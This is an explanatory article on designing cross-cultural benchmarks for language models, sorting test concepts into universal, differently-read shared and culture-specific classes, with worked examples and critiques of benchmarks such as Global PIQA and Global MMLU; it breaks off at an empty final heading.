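# Designing cross-cultural evaluations of language models: universal, shared and culture-specific concepts

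## What cross-cultural tests measure and why concepts are sorted

Cross-cultural evaluation tests language models in several languages to find out how well they work for people in different societies. Developers usually report one score per language. A score in Indonesian does not by itself show how well a model serves Indonesians, though readers tend to take it that way. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, reviewed more than 50 papers and concluded that a model can be fluent in many languages and still mishandle local norms. A low score may mean that the model handles the language poorly, or that it writes the language well but lacks knowledge about the people who speak it. Designers sort the concepts in their questions to tell such causes apart.

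The test itself is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule for comparing models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. An item is one question with its answer options, if it has any, and its answer key, which is the answer or answers the designer counts as right. A sum has the same key everywhere, but the key to a question about the traditional colour of a wedding dress holds only for a stated culture.

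*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses three benchmarks that test knowledge whose answer should be the same in every language, and two with questions whose right answer may change with the culture. A model that gives the same answer in every language looks consistent on the first three benchmarks but may be wrong on the other two.

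A benchmark's items are also a sample. Bean and colleagues point out that they come from a much larger set of questions that its developers could have written, and that the choice among them affects construct validity, which is how far a score is evidence for a claim about the phenomenon. When a phenomenon has several parts, as "works well for Indonesians" plainly does, they advise measuring each part separately.

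### Parallel and native sets

Designers get their items in two main ways. A parallel set contains the same items translated into every language tested. A native set contains items that speakers write in their own language.

*Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday common sense that more than 350 researchers built by hand, has a parallel set and a native set. For the parallel set, the organisers wrote questions in English with as little local content as they could manage, and native speakers corrected machine translations of them. This set has 103 questions in 131 language varieties. For the native set, speakers of 136 varieties wrote their own questions, and the organisers kept 100 for each variety. Because the parallel questions are the same in every language, a difference between scores in Swahili and French should come from the model. The native set doesn't allow this comparison,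 but it includes questions that nobody would have thought of in English.

The comparison assumes that the questions stay the same across languages. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, call this the Translation-Isomorphism Assumption, the assumption that every concept in one language has an equivalent in the other and that translating there and back loses nothing but idiom. They argue that some concepts, including honorifics, have no faithful equivalent. Their evidence is consistent with that view but does not establish it, and they concede that it leaves open whether more training data would fix the failures. A designer can still accept the weaker point that someone has to check equivalence. Equivalence means that an item measures the same thing, equally well, in two languages or cultures, and it comes in several kinds.

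A designer cannot tell what kind of concept an item tests from the kind of set it belongs to, because how an item was written does not determine what it tests. In the official native set of *Global PIQA*, the organisers labelled 59.9% of the items as culturally specific. The other 40% or so were originally written in languages such as Yoruba or Tamil but could have been asked anywhere.

### The three classes of concept

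A **universal concept** is one that people in all the tested cultures have and understand in the same way for the purpose of the question. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) gives the fact that objects fall when dropped as an example of universal knowledge. If a model answers such a question correctly in English but incorrectly in Amharic, the most likely cause is its weak command of Amharic.

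A **shared concept read differently** is a concept, sign or act that is known in several cultures but has a different meaning, use or value in each. For example, fire is known everywhere, but *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (2025), a study of models that interpret images, notes that it can stand for celebration, crisis or ritual transformation. The study describes models that link flames to the most familiar association, such as a festival, and overlook details that would have corrected them. A low score on these concepts suggests that the model is applying one culture's reading to another.

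A **culture-specific concept** is a practice, object or idea that belongs to one culture and has no true counterpart in the others tested. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) opens with the Persian ritual of *taarof*, in which a guest refuses food twice and accepts only at the third offer. A low score on items like this suggests that the model lacks local knowledge.

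Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe the closest published scheme to this one in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, which presents a benchmark in Chinese and Spanish. They distinguish full correspondence between concepts, partial correspondence, and "cultural vacancy", where a concept has no equivalent in the other language. The Chinese *guójiā* corresponds only partly to the Spanish *nación* (nation) and *estado* (state), each of which conveys a different side of it. The Chinese *yuan*, roughly the affinity that brings people together, has no Spanish equivalent, and they warn against equating it with *destino* (fate). Their categories describe a pair of languages. In a test of twenty languages, a concept has to pass in all twenty to count as universal, so fewer concepts qualify as languages are added.

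An invented example shows what the sorting buys. Suppose three models take a short-answer test in one language, with 100 items in each class.

| Model (invented) | Universal | Shared, read differently | Culture-specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 65% | 25% | 60% |

The three models have the same average score. Model A does about equally poorly on everything, as expected with a weak command of the language, because a model that misreads the question will miss it whatever the topic. Model B understands the language but makes mistakes where a familiar sign has a different local meaning. If this diagnosis is right, many of B's wrong answers will be correct somewhere else. Errors scattered at random would suggest another cause. Model C lacks local facts. More text in the language might help A a great deal, but even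 a lot more might do little for B and C if it was translated from English.

The average also depends on the mix of items the designer chooses. If the same three models take a test with 240 universal items, 30 shared and 30 culture-specific, B and C score 81% and A scores about 61%. A test so heavily weighted towards universal concepts will make B and C look ready for use in a place they have learned little about.

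Two of the languages that *Global PIQA* singles out show opposite patterns. The best model for Lingala, spoken in the two Congos, got 92% on the parallel set and 72% on the native set. For Isoko, a language of southern Nigeria, the best scores were 60% on the parallel set and 96% on the native set. *Global PIQA* interprets the Lingala drop as a sign that cultural knowledge lags behind linguistic ability. That is plausible, and correcting for guessing widens the gap, since chance gives 25% on the four-option parallel items and 50% on the two-option native items. The Isoko result is harder to explain, because a model too weak in Isoko to answer translated common-sense questions should not get 96% on questions that Isoko speakers wrote. Perhaps the native questions were easier or the translated ones read oddly; *Global PIQA* itself cautions that the native sets vary a lot in difficulty. Comparing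 the two sets is a useful start, but it cannot replace knowing which class each item belongs to.

The universal class needs the most suspicion because designers are tempted to put concepts there by default. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) reports that research on how far human concepts are universal has had markedly mixed results. Several large studies of text found that languages treat colours, actions, natural objects and kinship in very similar ways. Yet the Urhobo translator for *Global PIQA* had to borrow words for blue and yellow, because Urhobo has colour terms only for red, white and black. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that cultural assumptions run through test settings that look neutral. *Global-MMLU*, which translates the English exam-style benchmark MMLU, judges that 28% of the MMLU questions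 it sampled need cultural, regional or dialect knowledge.

### Etic and emic approaches

Concern about whose categories a test uses is older than language models. Anthropologists and psychologists discuss it using the terms *etic* and *emic*, often glossed as the outsider's and the insider's approach. *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) traces the terms to the American linguist Kenneth Pike, who coined them in the 1950s from the endings of "phonetic" and "phonemic". Phonetics describes the sounds of all languages with one common scheme, while phonemics identifies which differences in sound carry meaning for the speakers of one language. English speakers hear *rip* and *lip* as different words, so *r* and *l* are separate phonemes in English. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the *r* in *great* quite differently, but English speakers hear the same word.

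Pike extended the idea to behaviour in general. An etic description applies categories that the researcher drew up beforehand for use on any culture. An emic description records the distinctions that members of one culture treat as significant, whether or not they could put them into words. Killing a fly, for example, is the same movement everywhere, but it is trivial in some places and has moral weight in others. Pike wanted researchers to use both views together, like the two pictures in a stereoscope.

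The etic view has its own strengths. The anthropologist Marvin Harris, who did most to popularise the terms in anthropology from the 1960s on, studied cattle farmers in southern India who said they fed male and female calves alike. But the figures showed that male calves died significantly more often, in a region that had no use for male draught animals and a religious ban on slaughter. Harris concluded that the farmers were culling males by keeping them from their mothers' milk, which he would have missed if he had relied on interviews alone. A test of language models also needs some of the etic view, because results cannot be compared without common categories.

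Pike cautioned that a scholar's supposedly neutral categories may be only the emic view of the scholarly community. Harris replied that anyone who accepted this would have to give up on a science of human social life. Whoever is right, test designers face a practical danger that psychologists call an imposed etic, a category made in one culture and applied to others as if they shared it. According to Lancaster University's glossary entry *Emic-etic distinction*, etic research typically tests Western-derived models and instruments in contrasting cultures. For example, people everywhere make moral judgements, but a study that places them all on the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development measures them against one account of morality.

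Misclassifying a concept can do more than add noise to a benchmark. It can lower the scores of models with more local knowledge. For example, an invented item reads "Your host offers you food. What is the polite reply?", with the key "Accept and say thank you". Even if the item is translated accurately into Persian, a model that knows about *taarof* and declines the first offer is marked wrong, while a model that answers like an American guest is marked right. This happens because the item treats "the polite reply to an offer of food" as a universal concept, when it is a shared concept that cultures interpret differently.

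An imposed list of topics also leaves things out, and omissions are harder to spot than errors in the answer key because they don't show up in the scores. In *Imposed Etics—Emics—Derived Etics*, the psychologist John Berry saw a tension between studying one culture intensively and comparing many, but thought the two could be combined. His title lists the steps in order. Researchers start with a borrowed category, study each culture in its own terms, and then keep for comparison only what the cultures turn out to share.

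Guo and colleagues partly follow this approach. They take the meaning of each concept from scholarship within its own culture, and where a concept has no counterpart they leave the gap unfilled. But their nine categories came from general theory, and the Chinese and Spanish lists have exactly the same number of concepts in eight of them. Independent studies of two cultures would be unlikely to match so closely, so the categories probably influenced which concepts were chosen.

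The distinction between emic and etic concerns how someone builds a description, and Mostowlansky and Rota warn against equating it with who builds the description. A test is therefore not emic just because native speakers are on the team. If they fill in a template of topics designed elsewhere, they are doing etic work in their own language.

### Country and language as stand-ins for culture

The definitions above refer to "the cultures tested", but almost no test observes a culture directly. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 90 papers on culture in language models and found none that explicitly defined "culture". Researchers instead used a proxy, or stand-in, for it: geographical region in 37 papers, language in 35, and both in 17. The subject matter is a second proxy, so a study of "Indonesian culture" may in practice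 be a study of food in Indonesia. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) still describes country borders as the most popular way to mark off a cultural group in language-model research.

Designers have good reasons to group people by country or language, since both come with names, speakers and survey data, and a designer has to recruit somebody. This becomes a problem when the results are labelled with a broader group than the people who supplied the data. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 benchmarks and found one that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another that treats Arabic as equivalent to "Middle Eastern culture". They would still count the nation as one layer of culture, alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties.

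Everyday life can differ widely between regions of the same country. Madhusudan and colleagues asked five people in each of five Indian regions 611 questions about it, and accepted an answer for a region only if at least four of the five people agreed. All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 questions, but the answer was the same everywhere for only 52 of those (39.4%). Asked when shops most often offer discounts, people in the North, West and Centre named Diwali, people in the South named Diwali and Pongal, and people in the East named Durga Puja. Festivals and rituals had the least agreement of the eight topics. Counting every question kept on each topic, all five regions gave the same answer to 1.8% of the questions on festivals and rituals, compared with 22.6% for traffic and transport.

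Five people are a small sample for a region of hundreds of millions, and the matching rule was strict ("silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers), so the true level of agreement may well be higher. But it would have to be much higher before the answer key for a festival question could list "India" as the culture. When a question named no region, the eight models in the study picked answers from Central and North India 30 to 40% more often than they would have by choosing evenly, and a single national key based on those regions would have marked those answers correct.

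## Sorting concepts into the three classes

To sort a concept, a designer needs a list of the cultures in the test and a draft of the question, because the class can change when either of them changes. The designer then works through three steps in order:

1. Does the concept exist in every culture tested? If only one culture has it, it is a culture-specific concept.
2. Do people in those cultures give it the same meaning, use and value? The designer writes down any difference, since it may affect the answer to the question.
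3. Would the right answer to this particular question change with the culture? If it would, the item tests a shared concept read differently. If it would not, the concept counts as universal for the purpose of the question.

The order of the steps matters because many questions name a culture. "What do Māori call the greeting in which two people press their noses together?" has the same answer, *hongi*, in Finnish and in Swahili. A designer who began with step 3 would classify it as universal, although it tests local knowledge. Step 3 also works only after the designer removes any culture's name from the question. "What colour do mourners traditionally wear in Korea?" has the same answer in every language, but without "in Korea" the answer depends on the mourners' culture.

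Some concepts exist in, say, four of the six cultures tested. It is simplest to classify such a concept for those four and leave the item out of comparisons with the other two, because there it would test what people know about foreigners.

*Beyond English*, a paper on adapting English word lists for psychological research, gives almost the same list of ways a category can fail in another language: it may not exist, may not be equivalent, or may function differently.

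### What evidence settles each step

People who live in a culture can say what exists there, but step 1 also needs evidence about what other cultures lack. *From Local Concepts to Universals* (Bhatia, Ravi et al., 2024) introduced GlobalRG, a benchmark for models that interpret images. Annotators from 15 countries were asked whether the concepts chosen for their own country were common there, and they rejected only 1.3%. The paper reports no check of whether each country's concepts were also common in the other 14. For example, the *molinillo*, a wooden whisk for chocolate, is listed as Mexican, but people in the Philippines, another of the 15 countries, use the same kind of whisk, usually under the name *batirol*.

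Informants should see a picture or a plain description instead of a name, because someone who has never heard the word *molinillo* may have one in the kitchen. Ethnographies help with practices that few outsiders have witnessed, though many are decades old and customs may have changed since. Dictionaries are weak evidence of whether a culture has a concept. Large English dictionaries list *hongi*, although few English people greet each other with one. Urhobo has no native word for blue, but that doesn't mean its speakers never notice the colour of the sky.

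For step 2, people in each culture separately answer open questions: what is this, who uses it and when, and is it a good thing? Differences in value are easy to miss because dictionaries pair words even when one is more positive than the other. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, point out that *impressed* is plainly positive in English, while its Italian equivalent *impressionato* is more negative. Use can differ as well. The Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le* means roughly "you've worked hard", but according to Hsieh and Lian, who distinguish four uses, it also conveys the speakers' relative rank and what one owes the other. If the reference translation uses "good job" for all four, a model that does the same will get full marks.

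Large collections of text can show that two words occur in different contexts, and the designer can then ask informants about the difference. The designer also needs to check published claims about a custom with living people. *Decoding Psychological States Through Movement* (2026) repeats the familiar claim that a thumbs-up shows approval in many Western cultures but may offend in some Middle Eastern regions. It adds that gestures spread as people copy them from elsewhere. Messaging apps everywhere now have a thumbs-up button, so an answer key that relies on the older, offensive meaning could well be out of date.

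In step 3, informants answer the draft question without seeing the answer key, and the question names no culture. If people in Seoul agree on one answer and people in Leeds agree on another, the item tests a shared concept that the two groups interpret differently, even if the designer expected it to fall in another class.

### Symbols

People in all the cultures a test is likely to include know the colour **white**, so it passes step 1. At step 2, its meaning differs between cultures. Britons and Americans associate it with brides, while in China, Korea and much of Hindu India it is a traditional colour of mourning. A question about the colour of milk is universal because it doesn't involve these associations, but the answer to "A woman has dressed all in white for a family ceremony. What is the ceremony?" depends on the culture. Because many Chinese brides now wear a white gown for part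 of the day and red for another, that question should ask about tradition or give more context.

The **owl** is also familiar almost everywhere. English-speaking children learn that it is wise, an idea that goes back to the Greek goddess Athena. In Hindi, *ullu* (owl) is an everyday word for a fool. Many Kikuyu in Kenya have traditionally heard its call as an omen of death, and Japanese shops sell owl charms because the bird's name, *fukurō*, can also be read as "no hardship". "Do owls lay eggs?" is a universal question, but "A friend compares you to an owl. What does the friend think of your mind?" has opposite answers in English and Hindi. Indian informants may disagree about the owl's value, since the bird carries Lakshmi, the goddess of wealth, in many Hindu images.

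The value attached to the **swastika** differs extremely between cultures. Hindus, Buddhists and Jains have used it for many centuries as an auspicious sign. In Europe it stands above all for Nazism, and German law bans public display of the Nazi emblem, with exceptions for purposes such as teaching and art. If a test question is about the meaning of a swastika painted on a neighbour's front door, the answer in Jaipur is that the household wants good fortune. In Dresden a visitor would think of the far right, but a Hindu family there may mean exactly what the family in Jaipur means. The answer key therefore has to specify a community and a setting, because the language of the question is not enough to determine the answer.

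*Sankofa* is one of the adinkra signs, which the Akan of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire traditionally print on cloth. It often takes the form of a bird with its head turned towards its back, and it refers to a proverb about going back to fetch what one has forgotten. In a test of Akan, Polish and Japanese culture, it is culture-specific. An informant in Warsaw, for example, will recognise a bird but not the sign. This changes if the designer adds African Americans to the test, because many of them have adopted *sankofa* as an emblem of recovering an African past. It then exists in two of the cultures, and the designer has to ask whether both use it in the same way.

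### Festivals

People in many cultures mark a new year. If informants confirm this for every culture in the test, a question about what ends on the last night of the year is universal. Iranians celebrate the new year at the spring equinox and Ethiopians in September, so a question about the season in which the year begins is not universal.

**Lunar New Year** can move to another class with a small change in the question. China and Vietnam both name years after a cycle of twelve animals, but Vietnam has a cat where China has a rabbit. The correct answer to "Which animal gave its name to the lunar year that began in January 2023?" is therefore "rabbit" for China and "cat" for Vietnam, and translating "rabbit" literally into Vietnamese produces a wrong answer key. If the question asks about the year that began in February 2024, the answer is "dragon" in both countries, so that version is universal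 in a test that covers only China and Vietnam.

**Diwali** can supply items in all three classes. The questions in this table are invented.

| Question | Answer | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A family has 24 Diwali lamps and puts the same number on each of six steps. How many lamps are on each step? | Four, for everyone | Universal |
| What event do people remember at this autumn festival of lamps? | Hindus in northern India: Rama's return to Ayodhya. Jains: Mahavira's final liberation. Sikhs: Guru Hargobind's release from Gwalior fort | Shared, read differently |
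| In Sikh tradition, how many princes left Gwalior fort with Guru Hargobind? | 52 | Culture-specific |

The first question mentions Diwali but tests division. A designer who sorted by topic would group all three questions under "festivals", and a model's score for that group would mix arithmetic with religious history. The second question can't have a single correct answer for India, because Hindus, Jains and Sikhs there explain the festival differently. Hindu accounts also vary by region, and many Hindus in southern India associate Diwali with Krishna's defeat of the demon Narakasura.

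A festival officially recognised as one country's heritage may still be shared with others. UNESCO added Deepavali (Diwali) to its heritage list in December 2025. *A Glowing Recognition* (Embassy of India in Minsk, 2025) counts it as the 16th Indian element on the list, but people in Nepal, Singapore and Malaysia celebrate it too.

Hsieh and Lian describe a test item about a **festival of one people**, the Tao, who are Indigenous to Orchid Island, off Taiwan. The item comes from BETEL, a Taiwanese benchmark still in development. It is a conversation in which the listener keeps pausing, and the model has to infer that the listener doesn't know about the festival. A model could do this with no knowledge of the Tao, whereas a question about what the Tao do at their flying-fish ceremonies would be culture-specific. If informants in the other cultures interpret the pauses in the same way, the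 item is universal despite its subject. If some of them take silence as a sign of respect or disagreement, the item belongs with the shared concepts.

### Greetings

**The act of greeting** passes all three steps for a question like "Two friends meet by chance in the street. What do they usually do first?", as long as the correct answer is "greet each other" and the options don't require a particular gesture. The question "How do they greet each other?" fails at step 3.

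**Bowing** is a shared concept that people in Japan and Britain interpret differently. In Japan it is an everyday greeting, and its depth reflects the occasion and the other person's standing. In Britain people bow mainly to royalty, or to an audience at the end of a performance. An item about a person who bows to a new colleague tests this difference, since the greeting is ordinary in Japan but would look like a joke in Britain.

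The **kiss on the cheek** shows why it matters how broadly a concept is defined. Japanese people know what a kiss on the cheek is, but they rarely greet anyone with one. Japan therefore has to be left out of the comparison if the concept is "a kiss on the cheek as a greeting between acquaintances", but not if it is just "a kiss on the cheek". The definition should match what the question depends on. Cultures that have the greeting still differ in the details. Argentine men commonly greet male friends with a single kiss, while in France the number of kisses varies by region.

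Whether the Māori ***hongi*** is a culture-specific concept depends on which other cultures are in the test. In this greeting, two people press their noses, and often their foreheads, together and share the breath of life, typically during a formal welcome. It is culture-specific in a test of Māori, German and Brazilian culture. But Hawaiians have a related greeting, the *honi*, and men in several Gulf countries touch noses, so if either group is in the test, a question about pressing noses concerns a shared concept. A question about the shared breath might still separate Māori from Gulf practice, but the *honi* also involves sharing breath.

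### Other ways of dividing the field

GlobalRG has only two classes, universal and local. Bhatia and colleagues took 20 "human universals" from a published list of 369, choosing ones that a picture can show, such as festivals, greetings, dance and marriage. For each universal, they collected three images per country from 50 countries. A model receives a word such as "wedding" and must find matching pictures from different countries. For the local concepts, the model must draw a box around a named object, such as the *molinillo*, in a crowded picture.

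A "universal" in GlobalRG is something people do everywhere, though Bhatia and colleagues expect it to look different from place to place. It has therefore passed only step 1. If a question asked what a proper wedding or breakfast looks like, most of GlobalRG's 20 universals would count here as shared concepts that cultures read differently.

GlobalRG's results illustrate why the extra step is useful. Its diversity score measures how evenly the retrieved pictures are spread over countries. CLIP, an image model released in 2021, scored 94 out of 100 for its top ten pictures. Yet when Bhatia and colleagues looked at examples from three of the models, including CLIP, they kept finding white dresses at weddings and eggs at breakfast. Five pictures of white dresses from five different countries would earn the maximum score, so a designer interested in different readings of "wedding" would have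 to check what the pictures show.

*The GaoYao Benchmark* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three classes as the procedure above. Its example of a shared concept, the dragon, is a good one, since dragons are usually monsters in the West and auspicious in China. Its examples of culture-specific concepts are less convincing. It lists *namaste* as a greeting of India, but Nepalis use it too. It also lists *chunyun*, the rush of travel around China's Spring Festival, but Indonesians have a comparable mass journey home, *mudik*, at the end of Ramadan. Whether *chunyun* has a true counterpart depends on whether the question is about crowded trains or the Spring Festival.

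GaoYao also sorts mostly by dataset, which is quicker but less accurate than sorting item by item. Its universal layer contains a translated version of MMLU, even though Global-MMLU found that many MMLU questions need local knowledge. Its one-culture layer comes from *CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which divides knowledge of a culture by depth, from visible norms such as festivals, through habits, down to values, with 140 finer dimensions. This helps a designer cover a culture thoroughly, but it doesn't establish that anything is exclusive to that culture. For example, *CultureScope* opens with filial piety as a Chinese value, but Koreans and Vietnamese have it too, under names that come from the same Chinese character.

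Guo and colleagues' scheme of full, partial and no correspondence, described earlier, sorts pairs of concepts before any questions are written, so it is close to steps 1 and 2 and leaves out step 3.

Designers can also sort concepts by subject matter. *From Words to Worlds* (2026), a benchmark for machine translation, labels each expression as material, social, linguistic, religious or ecological culture, and allows only one label even where the categories overlap. It labels "Grain Rain", a period in the traditional Chinese calendar, as ecological. A designer couldn't learn from that label that the traditional Japanese and Korean calendars have the same period. Designers can use topic labels to check that a test covers enough areas of life, and the three classes to interpret its scores.

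### Which meanings vary across languages

Linguists and psychologists have compared word meanings on a larger scale than any panel of informants could. A designer can use their results to decide which concepts to suspect first.

Thompson and colleagues compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. They found each word's nearest neighbours in one language and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were equally close to the word's translation in the other. The neighbours of the English *beautiful* include *colourful*, *love* and *delicate*, while the French translations of those words lie further from *beau*. Identical patterns would score 1, but two different collections of English text scored only 0.53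 on average when compared, so 0.53 is a fairer standard than 1.

Words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives matched best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, and "feather" and "branch" only 0.12. Meanings also matched better between peoples with similar cultures, even after allowing for distance and shared linguistic history. Thompson and colleagues attribute the high scores to the tight internal structure of these sets of words. In a language that counts in tens, for example, the relation between five and ten is fixed. But a high score does not guarantee that words are equivalent. "Aunt" matched well, yet Hindi has separate words for a mother's sister and a father's sister, so a question that depends on which aunt is meant would still fail in translation.

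Studies disagree about whether concrete words match better across languages than abstract ones. Guo and colleagues found full correspondence mostly among concrete concepts. Of the large studies, Thompson and colleagues found no significant link between concreteness and how well meanings match, while Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found a strong one across 35 languages. Lewis and colleagues sampled 10,000 words at random and compared each with all the others, whereas Thompson and colleagues looked only at near neighbours of words from a chosen list. The wider sample makes the second result more convincing as a general tendency. But concreteness doesn't guarantee that a particular word will match, since Lewis and colleagues found moderate variation even in words like "water" and "sun".

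Their other result, which may be more useful to a test designer, is that languages group words into topics in similar ways but differ much more in how the topics relate to each other. For example, words for foods cluster together everywhere, but the distance between that cluster and the one for spirits varies. A symbol links topics, such as a bird and wisdom, or a colour and death. This would help explain why "owl" is easy to translate when it means the animal but hard to translate when it is used as a compliment.

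Emotion words vary even more than colour words. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) searched 2,474 languages for single words that cover two concepts. Persian has one word for grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for grief and anxiety. The study grouped the emotions in each of 20 language families by these overlaps and compared the groupings, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means full agreement. Emotions averaged 0.09 and colours 0.35. Two features were consistent across the families: whether a feeling is pleasant, and how much it arouses the body. So "Is this person pleased or upset?" is a better candidate for a universal item than "Is this person anxious or sad?" Even the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant feelings has exceptions, since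 some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has proposed that every language can express a core set of meanings, called semantic primitives. Current lists have about 65, including *I*, *you*, *good*, *bad*, *want* and *know*. If the proposal is right, these are the safest words for universal questions and for the plain descriptions that informants see at step 1. The evidence comes from close qualitative comparison, and some field linguists dispute particular entries, such as *all*. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, Fu, Chu and colleagues (2026) placed about a thousand concepts in 53 languages on 13 broad dimensions taken from brain research, such as colour, touch, time and emotion. Languages agreed much more on these dimensions (0.63 on their measure of correlation) than on the ordinary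 patterns of neighbouring words (0.33). The remaining differences varied with climate as well as culture. People may therefore share the outline of a concept but differ in the details, which test questions usually cover.

Chen's study of Wikipedia gets closer to the concepts that appear in cultural tests. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, compared the opening sections of articles on 150 concepts in 20 language editions. The concepts comprised 30 each from religion, politics, science and technology, and popular culture, plus 30 supposedly neutral ones such as chemical elements, numbers and animals. Software that turns text into numbers handles some pairs of languages better than others, so Chen subtracted the average distance between the neutral articles in the same two languages:

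*calibrated distance = distance for this concept − average distance for the neutral concepts*

A positive value means that two editions differ more on a concept than on neutral ones. Religion scored +0.034 and science −0.024. "Sacrifice" (+0.115) and "censorship" (+0.108) differed most, while "evolution" and "democracy" were among the most similar. When Chen repeated the analysis with two other text encoders, religion was still highest and science lowest, but religion was no longer significantly higher than the neutral concepts.

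A designer could use such a ranking to decide which concepts to examine first at step 2, but not to assign classes. Chen did not check the distances against human judgements, and a large distance may mean only that two editions emphasise different aspects of the same thing. A small distance can also mislead, because encyclopaedias may define "democracy" alike in countries where people use the word very differently. The neutral set is not wholly neutral. When Chen removed basic colours from it, the average distance for religion rose to +0.044, which means the colour articles had differed more than the other neutral ones.

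### Two objections to the classes

One could conclude from this evidence that the universal class is nearly empty. If "feather" has different associations in different languages, and some peoples, such as the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers, it is hard to name anything that every group understands the same way.

The procedure requires only that a concept work the same way, for one question, in the cultures tested. Different associations with "feather" don't change the answer to whether a feather or a stone of the same size is heavier. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) offer some support for common understanding at this level in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages*. They analysed existing brain scans of English, Chinese and French speakers who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own languages.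 A statistical model fitted to listeners in one language also predicted brain activity in listeners of the other two. This suggests that much of a story's content survives translation, though it can't show that the three groups would have answered every question about the story in the same way. Even Hsieh and Lian, who are among the sharpest critics of translated benchmarks, think translation is indeterminate mainly for certain kinds of concept, such as honorifics.

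The objection does matter in large tests. Suppose a concept has a 98% chance of keeping its meaning in each culture added to the test, independently of the others. After twenty cultures, about a third of the concepts that began as universal will no longer qualify. Real cultures are not independent, so the loss may be smaller. Still, a designer who tests twenty languages and has hundreds of universal items on social life left should suspect that step 2 was too lenient.

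The other objection is that the classes have no sharp boundaries. *Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) describes cultural knowledge as a continuum from what many regions share to what only one place has, and replaces the classes with a cultural specificity score, which is how common something is in a target culture minus its average commonness in the comparison cultures. The examples above fit this description. *Sankofa* has spread beyond the Akan, and the *hongi* has relatives of varying closeness. But the score still requires judgement, because it depends on the choice of comparison cultures. It also measures only how common something is. The owl is common in both England and India, so a score for the bird itself would be low in both and would not show that comparing a friend to one is praise in one country and an insult in the other.

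Step 3 is easier to answer than one might expect from the continuum, because an item's answer key either changes between two cultures or doesn't. Most hard cases arise at step 1, where designers have to decide, for example, whether a Gulf nose greeting is a true counterpart of the *hongi*. They can often avoid the decision by rewriting the question so that it depends on something only one of the greetings has, such as its place in a Māori welcome. If rewriting doesn't help, they can mark the item as borderline and calculate the scores with and without it.

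## Labelling questions and measuring agreement

Designers usually start from an existing set of several thousand questions and need each one labelled by what it tests. Published labelling projects have used a simpler scheme than the three classes. Under that scheme, a question is culturally sensitive if answering it requires cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, and culturally agnostic otherwise.

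### How Global MMLU got its labels

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) applied these labels to a sample of MMLU, a set of about 14,000 English-language exam questions in 57 subjects. They drew 50 questions at random from each subject, 2,850 in all, and 200 professional and community annotators read them in English. Between three and ten people read each question.

Annotators could give a question any of three tags. The cultural tag covered customs, beliefs, values and art, and came with a menu of broad cultures such as "Western" and "South Asian". The geographic tag covered landmarks, weather, laws and anything else tied to a region. The dialect tag covered slang and idioms from one part of the English-speaking world. A tag counted if at least half of a question's annotators applied it, and one tag was enough to make the question culturally sensitive. In total, 792 questions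 (28%) were culturally sensitive.

The 28% figure comes from a sample with the same number of questions from every subject, but MMLU's subjects differ a lot in size. Professional law and moral scenarios, both full of American material, make up about 17% of MMLU but only 3.5% of the sample. The share of sensitive questions in MMLU as a whole is therefore probably higher.

Of the questions with a single culture tag, 86.5% were tagged Western and 4% South Asian, the next most common tag. Nearly three quarters of the Western questions required knowledge of the United States. A model that does well on the sensitive part of MMLU in Swahili has therefore mainly shown that it can answer questions about the United States in that language. Sensitive questions made up 68% of the humanities questions, compared with about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics.

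The labels depend heavily on the guidance given to annotators. Singh and colleagues told them to count the coloured powder of Holi, Hume's philosophy and logical fallacies as cultural knowledge, but not evolution or the rules of football. The guidance classed miles and pounds as regional. Under these rules, a question about which fallacy an argument commits is culturally sensitive, even though a bad inference is equally bad in every culture. A team with narrower rules would have labelled fewer questions as sensitive.

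The labels also depend on how ties are treated. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, examined the individual votes for Global MMLU Lite, a smaller version with 200 questions of each label. The vote on 62 questions was tied between "no special knowledge" and one type of knowledge. The half-or-more rule labels all of these as sensitive, so ties account for almost a third of the sensitive questions in the Lite version. The share in the full sample may be different, since the Lite questions are not a random selection. A designer who adopts these labels should also get the vote counts and check whether a result holds without the tied questions.

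Singh and colleagues then copied the labels from the English questions to the translations in 41 other languages. Copying a label is safe for a question about the US Constitution, which needs American knowledge in any language. It is riskier for questions labelled agnostic, because an annotator who reads "aunt" in English has no reason to think of Hindi's separate words for different kinds of aunt.

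### Labelling questions in their own language

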